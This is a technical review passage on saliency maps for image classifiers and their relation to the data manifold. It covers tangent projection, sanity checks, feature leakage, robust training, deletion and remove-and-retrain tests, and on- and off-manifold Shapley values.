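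One objection to projection is that the normal part of the gradient also describes the trained model. If the gradient is (2, 3), raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, whether w₂ came from data or from a random number generator. A map that leaves out the normal part only partly describes how the model responds to its input.

The part of the gradient normal to the manifold can be large. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very weak random noise, this part's share of the squared gradient length equals the share of the average squared output change that comes from noise normal to the manifold. If the tangent part has 0.53 of the gradient's length, the normal share is 1 − 0.53², or about 72 per cent. They also found that ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with little or no regularization responded more strongly to random changes off the estimated manifold than to changes of the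 same size along it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training itself produces large normal gradients, so the normal part is not always left over from initialization. In their account, the boundary between two classes first moves very close to the manifold, then forms shallow dimples around the training images that put each image on the correct side. A steep normal gradient makes this easier because it allows the dimples to be shallow.

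One of their illustrations uses a flat sheet of images at height 0.5 in a cube. Since the height is not zero, training can change the weights that multiply it, just as it would change w₂ if every image had x₂ = 1. This is compatible with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, which does not apply to the sheet because it requires a subspace that passes through the origin. In both the sheet and the subspace cases, a small change perpendicular to the images may alter the predicted class.

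The objection is therefore correct for anyone worried about sensor faults or tampering, who should keep the normal part of the gradient. But this part is not evidence about which features of natural images indicate the class. Srinivas and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, because every class has probability zero there. The data therefore provide no correct normal part to compare with the model's.

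Retraining the same network from different initial weights can help to separate the two uses. If the normal part of the gradient changes between runs, it describes the individual model rather than the task. Agreement between runs is less informative, because weight decay or the network's design could push every run towards the same normal part without any evidence from the images.

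## Experiments that compare saliency maps with a known manifold

Nobody knows the exact tangent spaces of photographs, so Bordt and colleagues built datasets from images generated by decoders and computed the tangent spaces from the decoders' Jacobians. They trained ordinary classifiers on these images and split the classifiers' saliency maps into tangent and normal parts.

### Making the images

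In their generative method, Bordt and colleagues train a VAE on real images, then train a second network to label each image from its latent vector and its reconstruction. They decode random latent vectors into new images and label these with the second network. For MNIST32, a set of handwritten digits, the VAE had 10 latent numbers and produced 32-by-32-pixel images. The labelling network matched the original labels on 96 per cent of test images. To get clearer digits, they kept each new image with a probability equal to the square of that network's confidence.

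Their reconstructive method passes real images through an autoencoder and keeps the decoder's copies with the original labels. They used it where a decoder with few latent numbers could not generate realistic pictures. The classifier trains on the copies, so the saliency maps and tangent spaces are computed for the same images. However, the copies may occupy only part of the latent space, in which case some of the decoder's directions don't correspond to any variation in the dataset.

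In both methods, d is the number of latent variables that the designer chose:

| Dataset | Images | d | D | √(d/D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | Generated digits | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 | The same digits, enlarged | 10 | 65,536 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| Pneumonia | Chest X-rays | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Photographs of the retina | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 |

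A sixth dataset, EMNIST128, contains handwritten letters and digits.

The last column is the baseline for a random vector. If its D coordinates are independent and equally variable, each contributes 1/D of the squared length on average. This stays true if we rotate the axes so that d of them span the tangent space. The tangent part therefore makes up d/D of the squared length on average, and about √(d/D) of the length. On MNIST32, about 95 per cent of random vectors would have a tangent part between 0.06 and 0.14 of their length.

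For the X-rays, Bordt and colleagues report a baseline of 0.20, but the sizes they report give 0.35. Their figure would be right if the classifier received each grey X-ray as three identical colour channels, which would make D = 172,032. This is plausible because they started from a network trained on colour photographs. But a random map that was the same in all three channels would still have a fraction of 0.35. The fractions they plot for X-rays reach only about 0.40, which is weak evidence that the maps follow the anatomy.

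### Fractions above the baseline

On MNIST32, the mean fraction was 0.31 for the plain gradient, 0.40 for Input × Gradient, and 0.68 for the gradient of an adversarially trained network. A gradient of length 1 with a fraction of 0.31 has a normal part of length 0.95, so most of it is normal to the manifold. Even with a fraction of 0.68, the normal part has length 0.73, slightly longer than the tangent part.

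Bordt and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and SmoothGrad all had higher fractions than the plain gradient on every dataset. They contradict this in their discussion of MNIST256, where they say SmoothGrad did not improve on the gradient on MNIST32. Input × Gradient did best on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad did best on EMNIST128 and both medical datasets. When they repeated the whole MNIST32 experiment ten times with new random seeds, the order of the methods was the same in nine runs. In the tenth, no method seemed to improve on the gradient.

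These fractions are well above the random baseline, but a vector can exceed that baseline just by being smooth. MNIST256 images, for example, are enlargements of 1,024-pixel images, so all their tangent directions are smooth patterns in a space of only 1,024 dimensions. A vector drawn at random from this space would have a fraction of about √(10/1,024), or 0.10, which is eight times the baseline of 0.012, even though it would have nothing to do with digits or the classifier. SmoothGrad might score well on large images partly because averaging removes fine speckle, and most tangent directions of a decoder contain little speckle. A better test would compare each map with equally smooth random vectors.

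Input × Gradient has a further advantage. It multiplies the gradient by the image, so on a digit with a black background, the map is zero wherever the image is black. If the tangent directions were also confined to the roughly 200 pixels with ink, a random vector multiplied by the digit could have a fraction of about √(10/200), or 0.22.

The image may even be a tangent direction. If a dataset contains slightly brighter and darker versions of every image, brightening an image x by 1 per cent adds 0.01x to it, so x is tangent to the manifold. A useless classifier with the same gradient value at every pixel would then have an Input × Gradient map that is a copy of the image, with a fraction of 1. One could multiply the digits by random noise and measure the fraction to see how much of the improvement from 0.31 to 0.40 comes from the classifier, but Bordt and colleagues compare their maps only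 with plain random vectors.

### Alignment during training

Before training, the gradient's fraction on MNIST32 was no better than random. It rose quickly in the first training steps and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline.

The rise fits the earlier account of linear classifiers, in which training on the images changes only the tangent part of the weights. That account doesn't explain the decline, which may occur because the network separates difficult images by becoming more sensitive to changes normal to the manifold, as Shamir and colleagues propose. The curve alone can't confirm this, because the fraction would also fall if the tangent part shrank.

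The gradient also became more aligned when Bordt and colleagues trained a network on random labels. They conclude that networks learn some properties of the manifold independently of the labels. This weakens the case for using the fraction to judge explanations, because the gradient of a network that has only memorised arbitrary labels can be better aligned than chance even though the network has learned nothing about which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8.

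### Perfect accuracy without alignment

Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can classify every image correctly while its gradient is tangent to the manifold at about half of the images and normal to it at the rest. Their construction works in any number of dimensions above one.

An example is the outline of a square with corners at (−½, 0), (½, 0), (½, 1) and (−½, 1), slightly rounded to make it a smooth curve. Each point is labelled by the sign of x₁, and a small gap around x₁ = 0 is left out. A classifier whose score is x₁ makes no mistakes, and its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The gradient runs along the curve on the top and bottom sides, where its tangential fraction is 1, and is perpendicular to the curve on the left and right sides, where the fraction is 0.

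The theorem covers a two-layer network of unlimited width that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. Earlier research had linked ordinary training to such solutions. To check the result, Bordt and colleagues also trained a finite two-layer network on a problem of this kind. They conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment, so aligning the gradient requires changing the network or its training.

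The example also raises a difficulty for their criterion. The first coordinate determines the label, and the gradient (1, 0) correctly identifies that coordinate on all four sides. On the left and right sides, the criterion rejects this map because small steps along it leave the curve. But a step of length 1 from (−½, ½) in the same direction reaches (½, ½), which is on the curve and has the opposite label. A normal direction can therefore describe a real difference between two natural images that are some distance apart.

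### How people judged the maps

Thirty students took part in a user study, most of them without experience of machine learning. For each pair of maps they could choose either one or answer that the two were similar:

| Comparison | Question | Lower fraction | Higher fraction | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: gradient or Input × Gradient | Which better highlights the object? | 36 | 217 | 47 |
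| MNIST32: normal part or tangent part | Which is more structured? | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| MNIST32: two maps of the same image | Which is more structured? | 143 | 315 | 142 |

In the CIFAR10 comparison, the average fractions were 0.27 for the gradient and 0.43 for Input × Gradient. In the last comparison they were 0.32 and 0.38.

Participants' preferences were clear, but none of the questions were about the classifier. The instructions explained "structured" by contrasting randomly placed dots with the letter A. The tangent part of a map on MNIST32 is a sum of ten smooth patterns from the decoder, so it will almost always look more structured than the normal part. Participants would probably have preferred a random combination of the same ten patterns just as clearly.

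The CIFAR10 question is closer to how people use saliency maps, because it named the object. However, Input × Gradient carries the outline of the photograph into the map, which can help it highlight the object whatever the classifier does. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water, but this would count against the map in the CIFAR10 question. The 300 answers also cover only 15 pairs of CIFAR10 maps, so they are not all independent.

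In 2022, Bordt and colleagues claimed that better-aligned maps are "more structured and explanatory". In the workshop version, published in 2023, they claimed instead, from the same student answers, that such maps are more "perceptually-aligned". The new wording fits the MNIST questions better, because those questions measured how the maps looked. Bordt and colleagues still treated the CIFAR10 result as evidence that aligned maps explain more, which the CIFAR10 question can't establish.

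### Random tangent vectors and randomised networks

A random vector from the tangent space has a fraction of 1, even though the vector does not depend on the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore suggest the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues as a minimum test of whether an explanation depends on the model.

One kind of check replaces a trained network's weights with random values, either from the top layer downwards or one layer at a time, and measures how much the saliency map changes. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised at least 95 per cent of them. This second network does no better than guessing on new images, so a method that produces the same maps for both networks can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

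The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a method based on a network's last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight check, and it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0 when the network had trained on random labels. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients were harder to judge because the signs of their scores changed, but the shape of the digit remained so clear that an analyst could mistake the maps for legitimate explanations.

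Input × Gradient did better than the gradient in the user study and worse in the randomisation checks. Multiplying by the image could explain both results, since it gives the map a recognisable shape that doesn't depend on the network's weights.

The checks are less informative when an image contains one object, because a faithful map and an edge detector may highlight the same place. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore modified the check to use images with both a shape and a digit. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed this check, as its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed visibly from the maps of a random network.

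*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight check to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. Randomising the weights changed the maps greatly, and the paper takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights in the wrong way. For example, reversing every sign in a gradient map turns evidence for a class into evidence against it. The reversed map changes just as much when the weights are randomised, and the same fraction of it lies in tangent space, so a map can pass both tests and still be wrong at every pixel.

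### Images with a known answer

A more direct test uses images in which the researchers choose which part determines the label. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built such a dataset, BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals that carries no information about the class.

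The gradients of two networks trained in the ordinary way, a ResNet18 and a simpler fully connected network, highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained the same architectures adversarially, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this error feature leakage, because a map for one image highlights places where the useful features appear in other images. It can occur with only two pixels, where one is 0 and the other, which can be in either position, is 1 or −1 and determines the class. A classifier with the score x₁ + x₂ is always right, but its gradient is (1, 1), which highlights the blank pixel as much as the informative one. The score x₁|x₁| + x₂|x₂| is equally accurate, and its gradient at (1, 0) is (2, 0), which highlights only the informative pixel. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on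 a simplified version of BlockMNIST.

The map (1, 1) is accurate in that changing the blank pixel would change the score, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of the pixels that produced the current prediction.

Tangent projection could remove this leakage in some cases. If the informative pixel varies in strength and the other always stays at 0, the manifold near (1, 0) is a horizontal line. The gradient (1, 1) has a fraction of 0.71, and its tangent part is (1, 0), which correctly marks only the informative pixel. But if the uninformative pixel also varies from image to image, changes to it are tangent too, and projection leaves the map unchanged. Bordt and colleagues note that irrelevant objects make the tangent space a poor guide to importance. For example, an unrelated dog in the background of a photograph can move, which changes the image in a natural way.

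### The best possible classifier

Srinivas and colleagues try to solve this problem by asking what the gradient of the best possible classifier would look like. This classifier, called Bayes-optimal, knows how probable each image is within each class. If the classes are equally common, it calculates

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)} .$$

They first add a little noise to the images, so that this classifier is defined off the manifold too.

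An appendix to the 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues gives conditions under which such a classifier has a tangent gradient. Let m be the point on the manifold closest to x, and suppose the density of each class is a function q_c(m) multiplied by a factor h that depends only on the distance from x to m. If h is the same for every class, it cancels:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{h\,q_c(m)}{\sum_j h\,q_j(m)} = \frac{q_c(m)}{\sum_j q_j(m)} .$$

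A small step away from the manifold doesn't change m, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The gradient at an image on the manifold is therefore tangent to the manifold.

The argument depends on all classes sharing one manifold. Suppose instead that class A lies on the line x₂ = 0 and class B on the line x₂ = 1, that both are spread in the same way along x₁, and that the noise has variance t. The best classifier then uses only the distance to each line, and its log-odds for class A are

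$$\frac{(x_2-1)^2 - x_2^2}{2t} = \frac{1-2x_2}{2t} .$$

The gradient is (0, −1/t), which is normal to both lines. It is also the right explanation, because the classes differ only in x₂. If real classes lie on separate manifolds, as Brown and colleagues propose, even the best classifier may have a gradient with a large component normal to the manifolds.

Srinivas and colleagues also separate the signal in an image, which carries information about the class, from the distractor, which is independent of the class. In a task with cats and dogs on varied backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They state a theorem that the best classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, which excludes changes to the background. Their proof outline treats the gradients of the class densities as tangent to the data, which isn't true of the two lines.

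The distinction accounts for irrelevant objects such as the dog in the background, but Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for some datasets. When the classes are many and varied, almost any part of the background may help predict the label, so the whole image is signal. In that case, they don't expect even the best classifier's gradient to be interpretable as a map of important regions.

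### Robustness off the manifold

Adversarial training repeatedly looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss L, and trains the network on the changed image. If the change can have a length of at most ε, then to first order

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert .$$

The extra term penalises large gradients equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues point out that it still affects the tangent and normal parts of the gradient unequally, because the network needs the tangent part to fit the labels but can often reduce the normal part without fitting them less well.

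The linear classifier with gradient (2, 3) from the previous section makes this concrete. Penalising its gradient amounts to weight decay, which removes the normal part, w₂, but also shrinks w₁. If x₁ has variance 1 and the correct output is 2x₁, squared error with a penalty of strength λ is

$$(w_1-2)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The best w₁ is 2/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01, w₁ is 1.98 and the classifier is nearly perfect. For λ = 9, w₁ is 0.2 and the output is ten times too small. The fraction is 1 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell a good classifier from one that barely responds to anything.

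Srinivas and colleagues found a similar sequence in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used an autoencoder to estimate the tangent spaces, added random tangent or normal changes of the same size to each image, and measured how much the output moved. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks passed through three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The networks are accurate but respond more to normal changes than to tangent ones.
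- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The response to normal changes has fallen below the response to tangent changes, which has stayed roughly constant, and the networks remain accurate.
- **Excessive robustness.** The response to tangent changes falls too, and accuracy drops steeply.

The sequence was consistent across the training methods tested, with ten random seeds for each setting. This is good evidence that moderate robust training reduces the normal part of the gradient. Errors in the estimated tangent spaces would tend to mix the two kinds of change, hiding the difference rather than creating it.

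They also measured how closely the gradients resembled the score of a diffusion model, and found the greatest similarity in the middle regime. On ImageNet, the similarity rose with robustness. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where they also trained excessively robust networks, it eventually fell.

The diffusion score is an imperfect substitute for the best classifier's gradient, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. The two are related by

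$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla\log p(x),$$

and the comparison uses only the first term on the right. That term also covers features that the class shares with other classes. If two species of bird differ only in their beaks, the score for either species still involves the wings, while the best classifier's gradient involves only the beak.

Another experiment avoids this problem by using a known distractor, the letter A, which Srinivas and colleagues added to images of handwritten digits. They then put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter. This result agrees with the BlockMNIST one, although both experiments use simple images in which the irrelevant object is easy to separate from the digit.

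If a hospital uses robust training to get clearer saliency maps for its X-ray classifier, it gets a different classifier, which may be less accurate or rely on different features. The clearer maps explain only the new classifier.

### Inputs that CLIP assigns to a concept

The networks in these alignment experiments are small by current standards. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a larger model, CLIP, a 2021 model that compares images with captions. They examined which inputs CLIP confidently matches to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom", and how widely those inputs are spread through pixel space. They did not measure the fraction of CLIP's gradient in tangent space.

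They started from images of random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise CLIP's similarity score, until it reached 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple captions, and noise scores about 0.25. The resulting images still looked like noise. To measure their spread, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the variances λ₁, …, λ_D along perpendicular directions and combined them into the participation ratio:

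$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

This measure equals D if all directions vary equally and 1 if only one direction varies. With 150,528 dimensions, it was above 135,000 for the confident inputs and about 20 for real photographs. A string of meaningless letters gave about the same result as a real caption.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the inputs CLIP assigns to a concept fill almost all of pixel space, but their measurement supports only the narrower claim that such inputs are spread across nearly every direction. The participation ratio describes this spread rather than how much of the space a set fills, so a thin shell can have the same ratio as a solid ball. Starting from uniform noise also makes a high ratio likely, because the noise varies equally in every direction and small changes to it preserve most of that variation.

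The ratio of 20 for photographs does not estimate their intrinsic dimension either. The Gaussian data used earlier, with variances of 100, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, fill four dimensions, but their ratio is 1.02 because the largest variance dominates it. Broad patterns of light and dark dominate the ratio for photographs in the same way.

Comparing networks is more informative, because every network started from the same kind of noise. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Across 18 networks, the ratio was lower for those more resistant to adversarial changes, and it was about 250 for the most robust. In a few classes with especially low ratios, the optimised noise turned into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The gradient guided every change to the noise, so this fits the finding that robust training makes gradients follow natural variation more closely.

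Most of these paths start far from any photograph, whereas a saliency map uses the gradient at a real image. Salvatore and colleagues also started from real CIFAR-10 images and optimised them towards the class "truck". The distances from these images to an input the network classified confidently were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, and they differed between networks in much the same way. Splitting each step of these paths into parts tangent and normal to the manifold would connect the result directly to saliency maps.

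## Explanations and tests that remove parts of the image

A gradient describes how a classifier responds to tiny changes in an image. Many explanation methods make larger changes instead. They delete part of the image, run the classifier again, and treat the part as important if the score falls. Researchers use the same idea to test saliency maps. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their saliency scores.
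2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a supposedly neutral value, such as the average colour of the training images.
3. Run the trained classifier on the altered image and record its confidence in the original class.
4. Repeat with more pixels. The faster the confidence falls, the better the map.

### Why a greyed image is off-manifold

No natural change to a scene turns thousands of scattered pixels the same grey, so the altered image is off-manifold. It is also far from the original. If pixel values typically differ from the average by 60 levels, greying a tenth of the 150,528 values moves the image by about 7,400 levels, more than nine times as far as the camera noise moved it in the earlier example. Using pixels from another photograph instead of grey doesn't help much, because the result has hard edges and impossible combinations of objects.

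The classifier's confidence may therefore fall because the test removed evidence, or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. In the earlier linear classifier, 2x₁ + w₂x₂, a test that raises x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the output by w₂, which training left at its initial value.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They greyed a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 per cent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of greyed ones. New networks trained on greyed photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The greyed photographs still contained most of the evidence, so the original network probably failed mainly because they were unlike those it was trained on.

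### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test that retrains the network after each deletion:

1. Use a trained network to compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the highest scores in each image with the average colour.
3. For each percentage, train five new networks from random initial weights on the altered training images.
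4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images. A better map should cause a larger drop.

They compared each method with a random ranking of the pixels and with an edge detector. On all three datasets (ImageNet, photographs of birds and photographs of food), the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad didn't beat it either, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

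The poor results may partly reflect how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. When they squared the scores of the plain maps, without any averaging, the maps became slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so the plain maps probably used signed scores. A pixel with a strongly negative derivative would then rank last, even though the classifier is very sensitive to it.

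### What retraining fixes and breaks

Retraining the classifier on images with grey pixels means that its accuracy no longer falls just because the grey is unfamiliar. But retraining also replaces the classifier that the maps were meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to validate their test illustrates the difference. Each data point has 16 features,

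$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is non-zero only in its first four entries, so only those features carry information about the label. All 16 contain the shared noise η. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features as the most important. Without retraining, removing them quickly reduced accuracy, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

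They conclude that retraining correctly exposes a bad ranking. But the original classifier does use those 12 features. With unlimited data, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a - d\,\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01},$$

which is generally non-zero for every feature. The classifier uses the uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. A retrained classifier can do this with the four remaining features. Deletion without retraining was therefore right about the original model, while remove-and-retrain was right about which features the task requires.

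Redundancy causes a similar problem in photographs. If two regions both identify a bird, the original network may rely on only one, but a new network trained without that region can learn to use the other. A map that correctly marks the region the original network used then scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every copy of the information is gone, which is why they remove up to 90 per cent of the pixels.

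The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If a map marks a dog exactly, greying those pixels leaves a dog-shaped patch, and a new network can learn to recognise it. A random mask's shape doesn't reveal the class, which may help explain why it beat the gradient maps. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several later studies found problems with filling the deleted regions with a fixed value.

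Smooth maps have an advantage too, because a new network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but not a large missing patch. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation could be removed without loss until about 70 per cent were gone. Methods with smooth maps did better, and smoothing the maps of another method made it do as well as the best two. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Random patches would be a fairer control for those two methods than random pixels.

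### What people expect an explanation to describe

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. They argue that when one trained model's confidence falls after features are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause, and that a model for which the altered input was familiar would be a different model.

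Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike the training data, however, the model's output depends heavily on its random initial weights and the designer's settings. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a "mask" symbol. The model never saw that symbol while learning the task, so the explanation compares the model's prediction for the word with a largely arbitrary number.

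Hase and colleagues propose including altered inputs in the original training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label but with between 50 and 95 per cent of the words deleted at random. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of only 0.7 points and raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Training on altered inputs also changed the results of deletion tests. On a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve the model's confidence. For ordinary models, keeping only those words left confidence about 1.5 points higher than the full text did. For models trained on altered inputs, confidence fell by about 15 points. The explanations of the ordinary models therefore seemed excellent partly because of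 how those models respond to fragments they were not trained on.

Unlike remove-and-retrain, this approach can test one explanation of one particular model. But it requires control over the model's training, so it can't explain a classifier that a hospital already uses. Hase and colleagues tested it only on text, where deleting a word is simpler than deleting part of an object.

### Shapley values for two features that always agree

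Deleting one region at a time can miss redundant evidence, because the score may not fall until both copies are gone. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over everything else that might be missing. Let v(S) be the classifier's average output when only the features in a set S are known. With n features, the credit for feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

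This is the change in v when feature i becomes known, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features. The credits add up to the difference between the classifier's output for this input and its average output.

The formula doesn't specify how to choose values for the unknown features. Marginal sampling takes them from randomly chosen data points, ignoring the known features. Conditional sampling takes them only from data points that match the known features. Researchers also call marginal sampling interventional or off-manifold, and conditional sampling observational or on-manifold.

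Suppose two features always agree, with both equal to 0 half the time and both equal to 1 otherwise. The model's output is x₁, so it never reads x₂. For the input (1, 1), the two versions give:

| Sampling | Nothing known | x₁ known | x₂ known | Both known | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

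The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal sampling then draws x₁ at random, so half the time it runs the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. Conditional sampling always sets x₁ to 1, the only value that occurs with x₂ = 1. The credit for x₁ is the average of its effect when revealed first and its effect when revealed second, which is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 under marginal sampling and ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 under conditional sampling.

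If the model instead outputs x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁), its output stays the same on every real input, where x₂ − x₁ is always zero. The conditional credits stay at 0.25 each, just as tangent projection gives the same map for classifiers that agree on the manifold. But the marginal credits become (1 − c)/2 and c/2. For c = 10 they are −4.5 and 5, so x₁ appears to strongly lower the output, although it helped to raise it in the original model.

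### Shapley values on the data manifold

Someone could use this freedom to hide discrimination. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people, but the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks, because other features still carried information about sex.

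Another experiment used artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden value, except that in 1 per cent of the points the first five features were centred on the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found these points with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation should give the five largest credits to those five features. With marginal sampling, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling failed much less often. Marginal sampling failed because it mixes features from different points, which creates new outliers.

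This is strong evidence that splicing can mislead, though the example is favourable to conditional sampling, which here used the exact distribution of the data. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs. Frye and colleagues tried two ways to estimate conditional Shapley values:

- A variational autoencoder, with a second encoder that sees only the known features, generates plausible values for the unknown ones.
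- A surrogate network learns to predict the classifier's output from the known features alone. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average output over all inputs that match those features, which is v(S).

On handwritten digits, the mean squared error in predicting the classifier's output from some of the pixels was 0.0448 for splicing, 0.0257 for the autoencoder and 0.0121 for the surrogate. The surrogate is trained directly to minimise this error, so its lower error shows that it estimates v(S) well, but not that the resulting explanations are correct.

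The conditional maps of digits were more concentrated than the marginal ones, and their strokes were clearly visible. Frye and colleagues consider them more interpretable, but a visible stroke doesn't mean that the classifier relies on it. They also found that, with splicing, the classifier couldn't make sensible predictions until most of the pixels were known. This is better evidence against marginal sampling for images, because it means that the marginal map depends largely on how the classifier behaves when few pixels are missing.

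Conditional Shapley values are closely related to retraining. If a classifier's outputs equal the true class probabilities, v(S) is the probability of the class given the features in S, whatever the classifier does internally. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values for a single model trained on all ten features.

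### Filling the holes with a generative model

For photographs, one can make deletions look natural by having a generative model paint over the hole. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built a saliency method called FIDO on this idea:

1. Give every pixel a probability of being kept, starting at one half.
2. Draw random masks from these probabilities, and use a generative adversarial network to fill the missing regions to match their surroundings.
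3. Run the classifier on the filled images.
4. Adjust the probabilities to keep as few pixels as possible while the classifier stays confident. The final probabilities are the saliency map.

They also searched for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. This gave more artefacts, perhaps because an image can move away from one class towards any of ImageNet's other 999 classes.

On 1,533 photographs, FIDO's maps identified the most important pixels more efficiently than maps based on blurring or random colours. The test filled deleted regions with the same generative network that FIDO used, which could have favoured FIDO. But FIDO also beat blurring and random colours when it used two other ways of filling holes from their surroundings, so the shared network doesn't explain the whole advantage.

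FIDO was poor at locating objects. A box drawn around its highlighted pixels missed the object in 57.0 per cent of 50,000 photographs, compared with 41.9 per cent for Grad-CAM and 46.9 per cent for a box that was always in the centre. Chang and colleagues argue that a good map need not fill the object's box, since it may highlight useful context such as the net around a fish. They prefer a measure that favours small crops the classifier still recognises. FIDO scored best on it, with −0.021 against 0.433 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), but it has an advantage because it searches for small regions that keep the classifier confident.

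Filling a deleted region with natural-looking content can also restore the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. If FIDO deletes a goose's head, a good generative model may paint another one, because the rest of the picture shows a goose. The classifier's goose score then stays high, and the head is rated unimportant even if the classifier relies on heads. In the two-feature example, conditional sampling restores x₁ from x₂ in the same way. A better generative model would produce more natural images but also restore more of the missing evidence.

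### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers still disagree about which kind of sampling to use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispute as a choice between explaining a particular model and explaining the patterns in the data.

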